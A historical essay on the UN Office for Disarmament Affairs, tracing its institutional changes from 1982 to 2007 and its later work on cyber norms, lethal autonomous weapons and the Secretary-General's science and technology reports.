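# The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs: its history and its turn to emerging technologies

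## From department to office, 1982 to 2007

The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) deals with weapons and their control within the UN Secretariat, the staff who work under the Secretary-General. It services meetings, writes reports and gives advice, while governments make the decisions, mainly in four forums. All 193 member states sit in the First Committee of the General Assembly, which meets every October and votes on draft resolutions. The full Assembly then takes these up, and the results carry political weight but do not oblige any state to disarm. The Disarmament Commission, another Assembly body, has a UN mandate only to consider problems and make recommendations. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, with 65 members, exists to negotiate treaties. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty whose 128 parties meet to restrict particular weapons,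 such as blinding lasers, by adding protocols to it. The First Committee can pass a text against opposition, but the Conference and the CCW decide by consensus, and the Commission tries to, so a single government can block a proposal there.

In November 1982, the First Committee approved a draft resolution against stationing nuclear weapons in countries that had none, by 55 votes to 19 with 44 abstentions, according to its report, *General and complete disarmament* (United Nations, 1982). Under a consensus rule, any one of the 19 opponents could have blocked it. The same report contains the resolution that created the department from which UNODA descends.

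### The founding of the department

Until then a small Centre for Disarmament had done the Secretariat's work on the subject, and its workload was growing. In 1979 the Assembly noted that the disarmament agenda was getting longer and more complicated and that more states were taking an active part. It asked for an expert study of how the UN should manage this work. The United Nations' *Study of the institutional arrangements relating to the process of disarmament* (1981) arrived in September 1981. The following year a special session of the Assembly also asked the Centre to coordinate a World Disarmament Campaign to inform the public and win its support.

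Nineteen states, among them France, Mexico, Nigeria and Sweden, submitted a draft titled *Institutional arrangements relating to the process of disarmament* (1982) on 18 November 1982. The Assembly adopted it as resolution 37/99 K without a vote on 13 December, according to the United Nations voting record. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to upgrade the Centre to a Department for Disarmament Affairs, headed by an Under-Secretary-General, the third-highest rank in the Secretariat. The new department had to work within the UN's existing overall resources, and its organization had to reflect "equitable geographical distribution", meaning that its posts should be shared among the world's regions.

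The department began work on 1 January 1983. The United Nations' *Department for Disarmament Affairs* (1983), its entry in the Secretariat's organization manual, sets out its duties and structure. The department advised the Secretary-General and represented him when he asked it to. It provided staff and papers for the First Committee, the Disarmament Commission, treaty conferences, expert groups and the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which became the Conference on Disarmament in 1984. It also ran a fellowship programme and kept in touch with governments, research institutes and campaigners. Under the Under-Secretary-General's office were a branch for committees and conferences, a branch for information and studies, and a branch in Geneva. The information branch produced a yearbook and supported the expert groups that wrote disarmament studies for the Secretary-General. The manual did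 not give the department power to negotiate on its own account or to inspect weapons.

On 9 December 1982, four days before it founded the department, the Assembly addressed technology in general terms by adopting resolution 37/77 B, on renouncing the military use of new discoveries. The preamble expresses concern that scientific advances could "intensify dangerously the arms race". The single operative paragraph calls on all states to work towards a time when "ultimately" science and technology may serve peaceful purposes only. The word "ultimately" greatly weakens that call, and the Assembly named no weapon, set no date and gave no body a task.

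The General Assembly was more specific in other resolutions. In resolution 37/77 A, from the same day, it asked the Committee on Disarmament to intensify negotiations on a ban on new types of weapons of mass destruction. In resolution 37/99 J, a companion to the founding text, it asked the Secretary-General for a study of military research and development, with help from government experts. The department inherited both subjects. Its yearbook for 1983 (United Nations, 1984) has an eight-page chapter on new weapons of mass destruction and lists the research study among the work in progress. Eight of the 23 chapters cover nuclear questions. The department has been concerned with new technology since its founding, but in 1983 this was a minor part of its work and mostly meant weapons of mass destruction that nobody had yet built.

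### Demotion in 1992, restoration in 1998

Boutros Boutros-Ghali became Secretary-General in January 1992 and began reorganizing the Secretariat almost at once. On 21 February he announced a separate department for peacekeeping (*Establishment of the Department of Peacekeeping Operations*, UN peacekeeping website). But he reduced the disarmament department to an office and later made it a Centre for Disarmament Affairs within the Department of Political Affairs, according to *Annan Reform Plans Upgrade Disarmament* (Wurst, 1997). An Under-Secretary-General usually runs a UN department, whereas a director, two ranks lower, runs a centre.

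Boutros-Ghali's reasons for the downgrading are not very clear. The usual explanation comes from his successor, Kofi Annan, who told reporters in July 1997 that it was "a mistake" and that the UN had sometimes let itself be "stampeded into making cuts to demonstrate that we are reforming". Annan may well be right, but he was reversing the decision at the time, and Boutros-Ghali might have explained it differently.

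Annan announced the reversal on 16 July 1997 as part of a general UN reform. He argued that the end of the superpower rivalry had given every country a stake in multilateral arms control, and that the importance and complexity of an issue should determine how senior an official handles it. At the same news conference he talked about tracking the small arms that had done such damage in Albania and in the Great Lakes region of Africa, and about building support for a ban on landmines. Prvoslav Davinic, the Centre's director, told Wurst that the upgrade was above all "a political statement" about the place of disarmament after the Cold War. Davinic also knew that some developing countries feared a wider agenda would push nuclear disarmament aside, and insisted that it remained extremely important. Several UN officials gave Wurst a more mundane reason as well, that the head of Political Affairs,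 Kieran Prendergast, had no interest in keeping the disarmament brief.

The United States was uneasy about the plan but did not oppose it. Its UN ambassador, Bill Richardson, spoke of "a bit of concern". Princeton Lyman, the assistant secretary of state responsible for international organizations, asked how a department in New York would relate to the disarmament staff in Geneva, since the UN's human rights work had suffered from having two centres that did not cooperate well. He also asked why disarmament could not stay under Political Affairs. Wurst thought the plan might irritate conservatives in Congress, because the Senate had just voted to abolish the US government's own Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The size of the new department gave little reason for alarm. Unless the staff who served the First Committee and the Disarmament Commission came back from another department, it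 would have about twenty people, compared with some 400 in peacekeeping.

The Assembly endorsed Annan's reforms on 12 November 1997, with one change affecting disarmament. Annan had wanted a "Department for Disarmament and Arms Regulation", but governments changed the name to "Department for Disarmament Affairs" during informal talks, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNGA Endorses Reform Programme, New Disarmament Department* (1997). "Arms regulation" had been Davinic's more realistic description of the work on conventional weapons, so the new name may have reassured the countries that worried about the nuclear agenda. The department reopened in January 1998.

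Jan Mårtenson of Sweden and Yasushi Akashi of Japan led the original department, and Davinic, a Yugoslav, ran the Centre. Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka took over the restored department in 1998, and two Japanese diplomats, Nobuyasu Abe and Nobuaki Tanaka, followed him.

### The 2007 dispute

Ban Ki-moon took office as Secretary-General on 1 January 2007. On 16 January, *U.N. Move to Downgrade Disarmament Triggers Protests* (Deen, 2007) reported that he proposed to downgrade the department and possibly put it back under Political Affairs. *Disarmament Forum Stalemate May End*, by the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, describes the merger as Ban's actual plan and adds that it would have ended the department's political and budgetary autonomy. Many governments were angry that Ban had consulted nobody first.

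The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 117 mostly developing states, was the first to organize. Its past, present and future chairs (Malaysia, Cuba and Qatar) met and found that they all opposed the plan. They were worried partly by a rumour that an American nominated by the Bush administration would soon head Political Affairs. One ambassador compared this to putting a fox in charge of the chicken coop. Deen noted that the UN had an unwritten rule that nobody from the five declared nuclear powers should run the disarmament department, and that a merger would have bypassed it. But an Asian diplomat told Deen that the plan was a step backwards whoever led Political Affairs, because it would repeat the blunder of 1992.

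Disarmament groups made a more practical case. John Burroughs of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, in New York, pointed out that the department had technical expertise and institutional memory that had taken years to build. He thought the United States had lost both, along with a voice for disarmament inside the government, when it folded its arms control agency into the State Department in the late 1990s.

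Ban quickly gave way on the merger. By 23 January he was proposing a separate office under his own supervision, according to Deen's *U.N. Chief Moves to Restructure World Body* (2007). He presented this plan to a closed meeting of the Assembly on 5 February, promising the office "a direct line to me". A Special Representative or a High Representative would lead it. He did not specify the leader's rank, and diplomats suspected it would be Assistant Secretary-General, one step below that of the existing head.

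The argument then moved on to rank. *Activists Warn UN on Downgrading Disarmament* (Deen, 2007) reported that twelve non-governmental organizations wrote to all 192 UN missions on 7 February. Ireland, Sweden, Norway, Austria and New Zealand also had reservations, so the quarrel with the Secretary-General was no longer confined to the developing world. Jonathan Granoff of the Global Security Institute made probably the best argument about rank in a separate letter. He pointed out that the heads of the International Atomic Energy Agency and of the bodies that verify the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties were all at the level of Under-Secretary-General, as was the chief UN official at the Conference on Disarmament. A disarmament chief junior to them, he argued, would have trouble exercising any authority.

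The twelve groups also objected to placing the office close to the Secretary-General, which Ban thought would give disarmament more visibility and political momentum. They replied that a department at some distance from him is partly sheltered. Burroughs expected that an office directly under Ban would face pressure from both the five permanent members of the Security Council and the Non-Aligned Movement, and that its mandate would come to depend on who was Secretary-General. The objection is fair, but it proves less than the groups wanted. The department's head already answered to the Secretary-General, as every UN department head does, and Cora Weiss of the International Peace Bureau had complained in January that the merger would remove the department's "direct voice" to him.

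Resentment of Ban's methods made this worse. The Group of 77, a bloc of about 130 developing countries, refused to accept what it called artificial deadlines. India's ambassador, Nirupam Sen, privately told its members that the Secretary-General was the UN's senior civil servant: "He is not a king and the Secretariat is not a king's court."

The United Nations' *Letter dated 15 February 2007 from the Secretary-General* (2007) set out Ban's revised plan. The office would have its own section of the budget and keep the department's five branches. Ban admitted that the change might appear "at first glance" to weaken the UN's work on disarmament, but argued that greater visibility would strengthen it. He had also given way on rank by deciding to appoint an Under-Secretary-General. *UN Chief Relents on Restructuring World Body* (Deen, 2007) reports that Cuba's ambassador, speaking for the Non-Aligned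 Movement, welcomed that decision on 16 February. Singapore's ambassador, Vanu Gopala Menon, was satisfied with the substance but complained that the details had come out piecemeal, as if the Secretariat was thinking the plan through only because governments kept asking questions.

Ten days later the Assembly's president, Haya Rashed Al Khalifa of Bahrain, appointed two ambassadors to guide the negotiations on a resolution, one from Norway, which had been among the Western doubters, and one from non-aligned Sri Lanka. The Assembly adopted their text without a vote on 15 March 2007 as resolution 61/257. The text is in the Assembly's papers on Ban's two reforms, the United Nations' *Strengthening of the capacity of the Organization on Peacekeeping Operations* (2007).

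### What each side got

In the resolution, the Assembly supported an Office for Disarmament Affairs under a High Representative with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. The High Representative would report directly to the Secretary-General and take part in the Secretariat's policy decisions. The office would keep the department's "budgetary autonomy", structures and functions. Ban also had to report on the costs and the office's activities, and to submit a review of the arrangement to the Assembly session that opened in 2008.

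The meeting record shows that governments interpreted this differently (United Nations, 2007). Cuba, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, stressed the rank and the budget. Germany, speaking for the European Union, welcomed both but did not want the vote to become a precedent for Assembly control over how a Secretary-General organizes his staff. The United States said its support was based on Ban's freedom to manage the Secretariat. Japan stated that budgetary autonomy did not exempt the office from the UN's normal financial controls.

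The objectors won on nearly every point against the January plan, keeping the Under-Secretary-General, separate budget and branches that the department already had in December 2006. Ban got a new name for the department, a new title for its head and an explicit direct line between that head and himself, and he could show that he had taken up disarmament in his first weeks. The UN yearbook's chapter *Disarmament* (2007) calls the change a major step, but it also explains that the office would take over the department's functions and mandate, which suggests a rather smaller change.

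Some of the plan's opponents thought the United States was behind it, but the evidence is weak. When Deen asked Burroughs whether Washington was behind the move, Burroughs answered, "I don't know." The US mission welcomed the final vote, but that is little evidence of whose idea the merger was.

Ban first proposed moving disarmament into Political Affairs, then replaced that plan with one for a separate office. The two versions are easy to confuse, but UNODA has never been part of Political Affairs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page, *United Nations Office of Disarmament Affairs (UNODA)*, gets the outcome right but says Ban defended the move into Political Affairs on the ground that it would bring disarmament closer to him. In his February letter, he makes that argument for the separate office. The disarmament staff did work under Political Affairs between 1992 and 1997, as UNODA's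 short history confirms.

The new name took effect on 1 April 2007, and by July Sérgio Duarte of Brazil was High Representative. At the start of 2009 the office had a budget of a little over $10 million a year and, by NTI's count, 108 staff. Sixty-seven of the staff were in New York, including ten who worked for the Security Council committee that tries to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. The rest were in Geneva and at regional centres in Togo, Peru and Nepal.

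Ban's letter gave the High Representative four functions:

- developing and coordinating policy on disarmament and non-proliferation in support of the Secretary-General;
- advocacy with governments and civil society;
- supporting multilateral work on weapons of mass destruction, nuclear weapons above all;
- supporting conventional disarmament, especially on major weapons systems, small arms and landmines.

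The list omits computer networks, autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence. The United Nations' *Organization of the Office for Disarmament Affairs* (2008), the bulletin that formally set up the office, includes a duty to identify "emerging issues and challenges" and to recommend ways for the Secretary-General to respond. The office could therefore study a new technology and warn about it without asking permission, but it had less freedom to build a programme of work around one. Ban's letter allowed for "emerging mandates" only if governments chose to assign them, and any change to the office's programme had to follow from successful negotiations in the proper forum. The existing negotiating forum, the Conference on Disarmament, was deadlocked over its priorities, as Ban complained in the same letter.

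## Duarte, Kane and Kim: cyber operations and autonomous weapons, 2007 to 2017

Sérgio Duarte had spent 48 years in Brazil's foreign service when Ban appointed him High Representative on 2 July 2007, according to International Diplomat's *Interview with Sergio de Queiroz Duarte, High Representative for Disarmament Affairs*. He had belonged to Brazil's delegation to the 18-nation committee that discussed disarmament in the 1960s and sat on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the Global Security Institute's *Ambassador Sérgio Duarte*, he had also presided over the 2005 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five member states renounce nuclear weapons.

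Duarte's priorities in office were consistent with this career. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2011)* lists about 35 speeches, messages and articles from his last full year, a few of them by his deputy. More than half have nuclear weapons or weapons of mass destruction in the title or in the name of the event. Others deal with gun violence, military spending and the UN's disarmament bodies. None of the titles mentions cyber operations or autonomous weapons. Titles are only a rough guide to content, so Duarte may have touched on either subject in passing, but new technology was not the focus of his public role. He retired in February 2012.

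### Cyber operations, the earlier case

UNODA worked on cyber operations in these years because governments had given it the job. In 1998 Russia submitted a resolution on information security to the First Committee, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote. Several Groups of Governmental Experts followed, with UNODA as their secretariat. Each group brought together delegates from a limited number of countries to study the subject, and it could report only what all of them accepted.

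The first group began work in 2004 and ended without agreeing on a report. The second agreed on a first set of recommendations in 2010, twelve years after Russia's resolution. It recommended norms to protect critical infrastructure, measures to build confidence and reduce risk, exchanges of information about national laws and strategies, and help for less developed countries, according to UN Geneva (2012). Ban wrote in his foreword that governments had "only begun to develop the norms" they needed.

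A third group went further in its 2013 report. Duarte's successor, Angela Kane, identified its main result in *The New Zealand Lectures on Disarmament* (2014) as the experts' agreement that norms derived from existing international law apply to the use of information technology. They still disagreed over whether states also needed new norms or should just apply the existing ones better. In 2015 a fourth group added a list of voluntary norms for responsible state behaviour.

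Kane explained that cyber operations were an awkward subject for the UN because the organization rests on the sovereign equality of states, while these operations cross borders easily and the culprit is often hard to identify. States also disagreed about when a cyber operation amounts to a "threat or use of force", which the UN Charter prohibits. She acknowledged that governments had not previously treated cyberweapons as a disarmament issue. The expert groups brought the subject into UNODA's work, but they dealt with how states should behave and did not negotiate a weapons ban.

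### Kane takes over

Kane, a German, joined the Secretariat in 1977. She was Under-Secretary-General for Management, responsible for an $11 billion annual budget, before she became High Representative in March 2012. She was the first woman in the post.

Chemical weapons soon took up much of Kane's time. In August 2013 rockets killed hundreds of people in the Damascus suburbs of Ghouta, and Kane flew to Damascus to negotiate access for UN inspectors. The inspectors, led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, reported in September that the rockets had carried the nerve agent sarin. They had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn and handed over its declared stocks for destruction. The investigation no doubt helped, but Syria was also under threat of American air strikes, which a deal between Russia and the United States averted.

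Nuclear weapons were still Kane's main public subject. Of the six lectures she gave in New Zealand in April 2014, only the one in Christchurch was mainly about emerging technologies. In it she named military nanotechnology, genetically engineered bioweapons, drones, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons, among others, and said such technologies would need new controls, "some political, some legal". She thought international humanitarian law, the rules that limit how wars may be fought, could unite campaigners who otherwise worked on one weapon at a time.

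In the same lecture, Kane warned how easily UN talks on a new technology can stall. By her count, about 88 states had drones. She wanted governments to report their armed drones to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, a voluntary record of arms transfers. But several expert panels on missiles and a group on the Register itself had failed to agree on anything substantive about drones.

### How autonomous weapons reached the UN

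The issue of autonomous weapons came to the UN through its human rights work. In 2010 the special rapporteur on unlawful killings, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council and does not work for UNODA, asked the UN to convene an expert group on robotic weapons, without much effect. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page case against "killer robots". It cited predictions that weapons able to choose and attack targets on their own could exist within 20 to 30 years. The following April a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a treaty banning such weapons before anyone deployed them.

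The next rapporteur, the South African lawyer Christof Heyns, took up the subject in the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), dated 9 April. Heyns noted that governments able to build these weapons said they had no plans to use them. He was not very reassured, because armed forces had first used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance, and had dropped their inhibitions once a weapon offered an advantage. He also wrote that before a technology exists, nobody knows enough about its risks to regulate it well, and that afterwards the people with a stake in it may be too powerful to stop.

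Heyns took seriously the argument by some scholars that autonomous weapons, kept within proper limits, could make war more humane and save lives. If so, rejecting them outright might itself fail to protect life. That may be why he asked for a pause and left open the question of a permanent ban. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reports that he called on states to halt the production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of the weapons until they had agreed on a framework for them. He also called on the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a high-level panel to work out the framework.

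The Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013. According to *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013) by Article 36, a British organization in the campaign, this was the first time states had discussed the subject in an international forum. Twenty-six states saw a need for further debate, according to UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN. The United Kingdom said that existing rules were sufficient and that it would not support a ban.

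The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN's Angela Kane on killer robots* dates the High Representative's first public statement on autonomous weapons to the same day. In a Huffington Post article in July, Kane endorsed Heyns's concerns, called for "some global standards" and asked states for restraint and transparency in the meantime. She also argued for handling the subject in her own part of the UN, saying that its disarmament forums, particularly the First Committee, were well suited to it.

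### The Advisory Board

The best evidence that UNODA acted on its own initiative comes from the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, which the office serves. The board meets in private twice a year. The Secretary-General chooses its members, about 15 in all, to serve in a personal capacity, although in 2013 some were also officials of the United States, Russia and China. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013) says that members had regularly asked to discuss new technologies as well as nuclear and conventional arms, and that Ban therefore put new technologies on the board's 2013 agenda.

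Michael Spies of UNODA briefed the board on it at a session that began on 27 February, before the campaign's launch and about six weeks before Heyns's report. At that stage the board was talking mainly about drones rather than autonomous weapons. Members had trouble focusing on any one aspect, and some found the whole topic too broad.

By its second session, in late June, the board had concluded that existing armed drones were under a human operator's control, so concerns about them were mostly about whether states obeyed existing law, but that fully autonomous weapons might need new disarmament measures. It recommended that Ban consider commissioning a thorough study, and that he use it as the basis for promoting talks among governments, either in an existing forum such as the CCW or in a new one. Such talks might lead to a code of conduct or a "road map".

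The University of Pretoria, where Heyns taught, counts the board's work among the responses to his report in *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems*. The February session cannot have been a response, but the June session plausibly was. It took place a month after the Human Rights Council debate, and Maya Brehm, a member of the campaign, spoke there. The board's report also uses Heyns's term, "lethal autonomous robotics". UNODA and the board had probably opened a general discussion of new technology, which Heyns and the campaigners then focused on autonomous weapons.

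### The CCW takes the subject

Many governments spoke about killer robots for the first time at the General Assembly that October, according to Human Rights Watch (2014). The CCW's parties took the decisive step at their annual meeting in November. The provisional agenda circulated by the United Nations (2013) had no item on autonomous weapons. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, who was to chair the meeting, held informal consultations and found that states were interested in starting work. On 11 November he proposed three days of expert talks the following year on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems", according to Reaching Critical Will (2013), a disarmament monitoring group. The parties lengthened the talks to four days and adopted the mandate by consensus on 15 November. It committed them only to a discussion and a report from the chair.

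Ban had sent the meeting a message encouraging it to look at "all aspects" of autonomous weapons. In March 2014 he told the Advisory Board that he had done so because of its recommendations, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters concludes its 61st session* (2014). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Advising the UN Secretary-General* reports that Kane credited the board with a "big impact" on the CCW's decision. She added that the mandate had "helped to reaffirm the central relevance of the United Nations" in disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament was still deadlocked, so UNODA had good reason to welcome a new subject that governments would discuss.

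Kane may have overstated the board's role, since she was thanking its members in person. The board had also wanted a study before any talks, but the CCW's parties went straight to talks. UN Geneva's *Acting Director-General of UNOG urges CCW meeting to take bold action* reports that Michael Møller, then the acting head of the UN's Geneva office, thanked the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots for bringing the weapons to the attention of states and into the UN. He named Jayantha Dhanapala, the former head of the disarmament department, among the campaign's leaders. The campaign and Heyns seem to have created the demand for talks, and France turned it into a mandate that every party could accept. Earlier work by UNODA and the board helped, but the talks might have happened without it.

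The CCW had advantages as a forum. Møller pointed out that its parties can both discuss a weapon and negotiate rules for it, and that they allow the Red Cross, academics and campaigners to take part. The parties had also used the CCW to ban blinding lasers before anyone had used them in battle. Kane and several members of the Advisory Board cited the same precedent.

Moving the subject to the CCW also had drawbacks. Heyns had written about life and death in general, including states' use of autonomous weapons outside armed conflict, while the CCW mainly deals with war. Its consensus rule also gave the military powers a veto, which probably made the CCW more attractive to them. Heyns did not get the moratorium or the panel he had called for.

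### Autonomy and human control

Heyns had defined the weapons as robotic systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch were in opposing camps but used very similar definitions, which left much open to dispute.

One difficulty was human supervision. Experts commonly distinguished weapons with a human "in the loop", who decides to fire, from weapons with a human "on the loop", who watches and can override the machine, and from weapons that leave humans "out of the loop". The Advisory Board treated these as three categories, but Heyns doubted that the second could remain a separate category. A robot may act within a fraction of a second, on information the supervisor cannot see, so the power to override it would be of little use. He would have counted such a weapon as autonomous.

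Existing weapons also made autonomous weapons hard to define. Article 36's *Presentation to UN Secretary-General's Advisory Board on disarmament* (2014) notes that certain mines, missiles and munitions with sensors already act without direct human intervention. A broad definition could therefore cover weapons that armies had owned for years, while a narrow one might cover nothing that existed. TimesLIVE's *Killer robots ready to suit up* (2014) reports that Huw Williams of the defence publisher IHS Jane's knew of no programme to build a killer robot. Article 36 suggested starting from the machine actions that people already accept and asking what limits of time, place and effect make them acceptable. A weapon acting beyond those limits would no longer be under "meaningful human control".

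That phrase caught on quickly. Simon-Michel chaired the first expert meeting, held in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Delegates from 87 countries attended, which UNODA's CCW support unit called a "record turn-out" for such a meeting, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2014). They discussed the technology, ethics, law and military consequences. Article 36 reported that most of the countries that spoke, including France, Germany, Mexico and the United Kingdom, stressed human control over decisions to attack. Only five countries had called for a ban by that July.

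The phrase "meaningful human control" settled little, because a government could favour human control and still hold, as Britain did, that existing law already secured it. Kane told the Advisory Board in July that meaningful human control was widely favoured, but that nobody had resolved how autonomous weapons could be used lawfully.

A few weeks later she went much further. In an interview that TimesLIVE carried in August, she said of a weapon that fires without human intervention, "I think it should be outlawed." She presented part of this as a personal belief, and said the decision lay with the states able to develop the weapons. UNODA's regional centre in Nepal nonetheless publicized her call on its website, in *High Representative Kane in Telegraph (UK) Article Calling for Pre-emptive Ban* (2014). Kane, whose office serves all governments, had taken a side in a dispute among them, in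 her clearest use of the post's freedom to advocate. The CCW's parties went no further that year than another round of talks. Reaching Critical Will's *Discussions on deadly weapons* (2014) reports that they extended the mandate in November.

The second meeting opened on 13 April 2015. Human Rights Watch (2015) counted support for meaningful human control in nearly two-thirds of the governments' opening statements. Almost every speaker wanted the talks to continue, but they still did not agree on what to do.

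### Kim and the 2016 decision

Ban announced in March 2015 that Kane would leave, and Kim Won-soo took over that June. Kim, a South Korean diplomat since 1978, had been one of Ban's closest advisers since Ban took office. In June 2013, as Ban's adviser on management reform, he had tried to reassure the Advisory Board that the UN's disarmament research institute would keep its independence after a reorganization. Board members complained that he offered no evidence of how this would work.

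Kim began as Acting High Representative, with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. UNODA's archive of statements still lists him as Acting High Representative in December 2015, but as High Representative by April 2016.

Kim's public work dealt with technology more than Duarte's did, but mostly with cyber security and outer space. UNODA's *High Representative Statements (2016)* (2016) lists about fifty items. Three are for events on cyber security, including one on its links with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and three are for events on space. Most of the rest concern weapons of mass destruction and small arms, and no title mentions autonomous weapons. Kim may well have discussed them in speeches on other subjects, but it is hard to credit him with leading the push for formal talks that year.

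In 2015, more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed an open letter warning of a military AI arms race (Sauer 2016, *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*). By October 2016 the CCW's parties had held three informal meetings and were due to decide in December what to do next.

They did so at the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, held in Geneva from 12 to 16 December 2016. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) restates the decision to establish an "open-ended" Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons. "Open-ended" means that every party to the CCW can take part, whereas the cyber groups had limited membership. At the informal meetings, governments had exchanged views and left the chair to report on them, but in the new group their own delegates would have to agree on a report. The parties had not agreed on a definition of the weapons or decided to negotiate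 a treaty. The group was still at work in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2025).

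## Nakamitsu makes technology a stated priority, 2017 to 2022

António Guterres became Secretary-General in January 2017, and on 29 March he announced that Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan would succeed Kim. She took office on 1 May, according to *Izumi Nakamitsu*, a profile on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The Japan Times (2017) reported that she was 53, had joined the UN in 1989 and would be the first Japanese woman to serve as an Under-Secretary-General at headquarters.

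Nakamitsu had worked mostly in refugee work, peacekeeping and development, unlike Duarte, who had come to the post from nuclear diplomacy. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Izumi Nakamitsu of Japan High Representative for Disarmament Affairs* lists postings with the refugee agency in the former Yugoslavia, Turkey and northern Iraq, six years at a democracy institute in Stockholm, a professorship in Tokyo and two director's posts in peacekeeping. When Guterres chose her, she was running the crisis response unit of the UN Development Programme. She had also belonged to Kofi Annan's UN reform team, though her official biography does not connect her with the restoration of the disarmament department.

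### The 2018 Agenda for Disarmament

On 24 May 2018, Guterres launched an Agenda for Disarmament at the University of Geneva. In his speech, which UNA-UK reproduced, he said that the Agenda "goes beyond nuclear weapons".

UNODA published the full text as *Securing Our Common Future* (2018), but Guterres signed the foreword and called it "my agenda". He thanked governments, independent experts and members of civil society for their contributions but did not name a drafter. UNODA probably did much of the writing, since it has most of the Secretariat's expertise on disarmament. Guterres called the text a "non-paper", a diplomatic term for a document with no official standing, and wrote that he did not mean to impose any measures on governments.

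The Agenda has five parts. The first argues that the world needs a new approach to disarmament, and the last deals with institutions and partnerships. In between, one part covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with outer space and new strategic weapons. Another covers conventional arms, including armed drones. Part IV, "Disarmament for Future Generations", deals with emerging technologies in seven pages and makes eight commitments:

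- Guterres would raise awareness of new weapon technologies, including through a report to the General Assembly in 2018.
- UNODA and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) would organize an informal exchange among states about how they check that new weapons are lawful.
- UNIDIR would support governments' discussions with impartial studies.
- UNIDIR would bring governments, researchers, campaigners and companies together to discuss particular technologies.
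- Guterres would work with scientists, engineers and industry to encourage responsible innovation.
- Guterres would support states in drawing up new measures, whether "political or legally binding", to keep humans in control of the use of force at all times.
- Guterres would offer his good offices, meaning his services as a go-between, to prevent or settle conflicts over malicious cyber activity.
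- Guterres would encourage states to follow the emerging norms for responsible behaviour in cyberspace.

Several of these are so loosely worded that almost any activity would fulfil them. The Secretariat produced the reports, and UNODA worked with engineers. UNIDIR has published studies on military AI, drones and cloud computing, and held a conference on quantum technologies in November 2024. Governments did most of the work on cyberspace. The Assembly created two bodies in 2018, a working group open to all member states and another small expert group, and both agreed on reports in 2021. There is much less evidence of results from the exchange on weapon reviews and the offer of good offices.

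Guterres also needed help from governments. On *Securing our common future, An Agenda for Disarmament*, a page that tracks the Agenda's actions, the United Nations invites them to back particular actions with money or political support, as "champions" or "supporters". The UN last updated the page on 5 November 2021, but the work may have continued, since the UN budget plan for 2026 still lists the Agenda among the documents that inform UNODA's work.

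The commitment on human control was the most political of the eight. Guterres noted that weapons have carried out some functions without an operator since the V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War. He argued that those weapons were predictable, whereas autonomous weapons might act in ways nobody expected or could explain. He urged states to refrain from developing weapons whose lawfulness was in doubt.

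But the Agenda does not call for a ban. It records that a growing number of states wanted one and that others thought existing law was enough, and a purely political arrangement would satisfy the commitment. Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* describes the commitment as an offer of support to states, which is about right.

Nuclear weapons remained the office's main concern. UNODA's yearbook for 2021 has about 40 pages on nuclear disarmament, seven on information technology and two on the CCW's autonomous weapons group.

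### A yearly report on technology

Guterres's first commitment was partly to deliver a report that governments had already requested in 2017. India brought science and technology to the First Committee in 1988, according to UNODA's history of the subject, and the General Assembly asked for a report by 129 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. The Secretary-General delivered it in 1990, covering nuclear, space, materials and information technology, and biotechnology. The Assembly passed no resolution on the subject between 2006 and 2017, when it asked, without a vote, for the new report.

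That report appeared in 2018, and the Assembly has asked for another every year since. The United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security* (2018) records that India and nine other countries submitted the draft resolution welcoming the first report and requesting a second, and that eleven more joined as sponsors. The five permanent members of the Security Council did not sponsor it, but none of them forced a vote.

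The 2018 resolution lists the first report's main subjects as AI and autonomous systems, biology and chemistry, missiles and missile defence, space, electromagnetic technologies and materials. The list omits cyber operations, perhaps because the Assembly already had separate talks on them. By 2020 digital technologies had their own chapter.

UNODA prepares the reports, although they go out in the Secretary-General's name. UNODA's *Report of the Secretary-General on current developments in science and technology* (2020) is a longer edition, produced to carry out the Agenda's commitment to raise awareness. In the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement of 2024, heads of government asked for the series to continue. The United Nations' *Action 27(e)* sets UNODA a deadline of 31 August 2026 for that year's edition.

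The treatment of AI changed a good deal over these years. In the first report, AI shared a heading with autonomous systems, and it still did in the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2020). The 2020 edition is mainly about machines that move and shoot. It identifies mobility as the main military use of autonomy, such as in aircraft that land themselves on carriers. It sorts systems by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop, and mentions decision-making software only in passing. UNODA wrote that more general AI abilities were "arguably still not sophisticated enough" for many of the weapon applications people could imagine.

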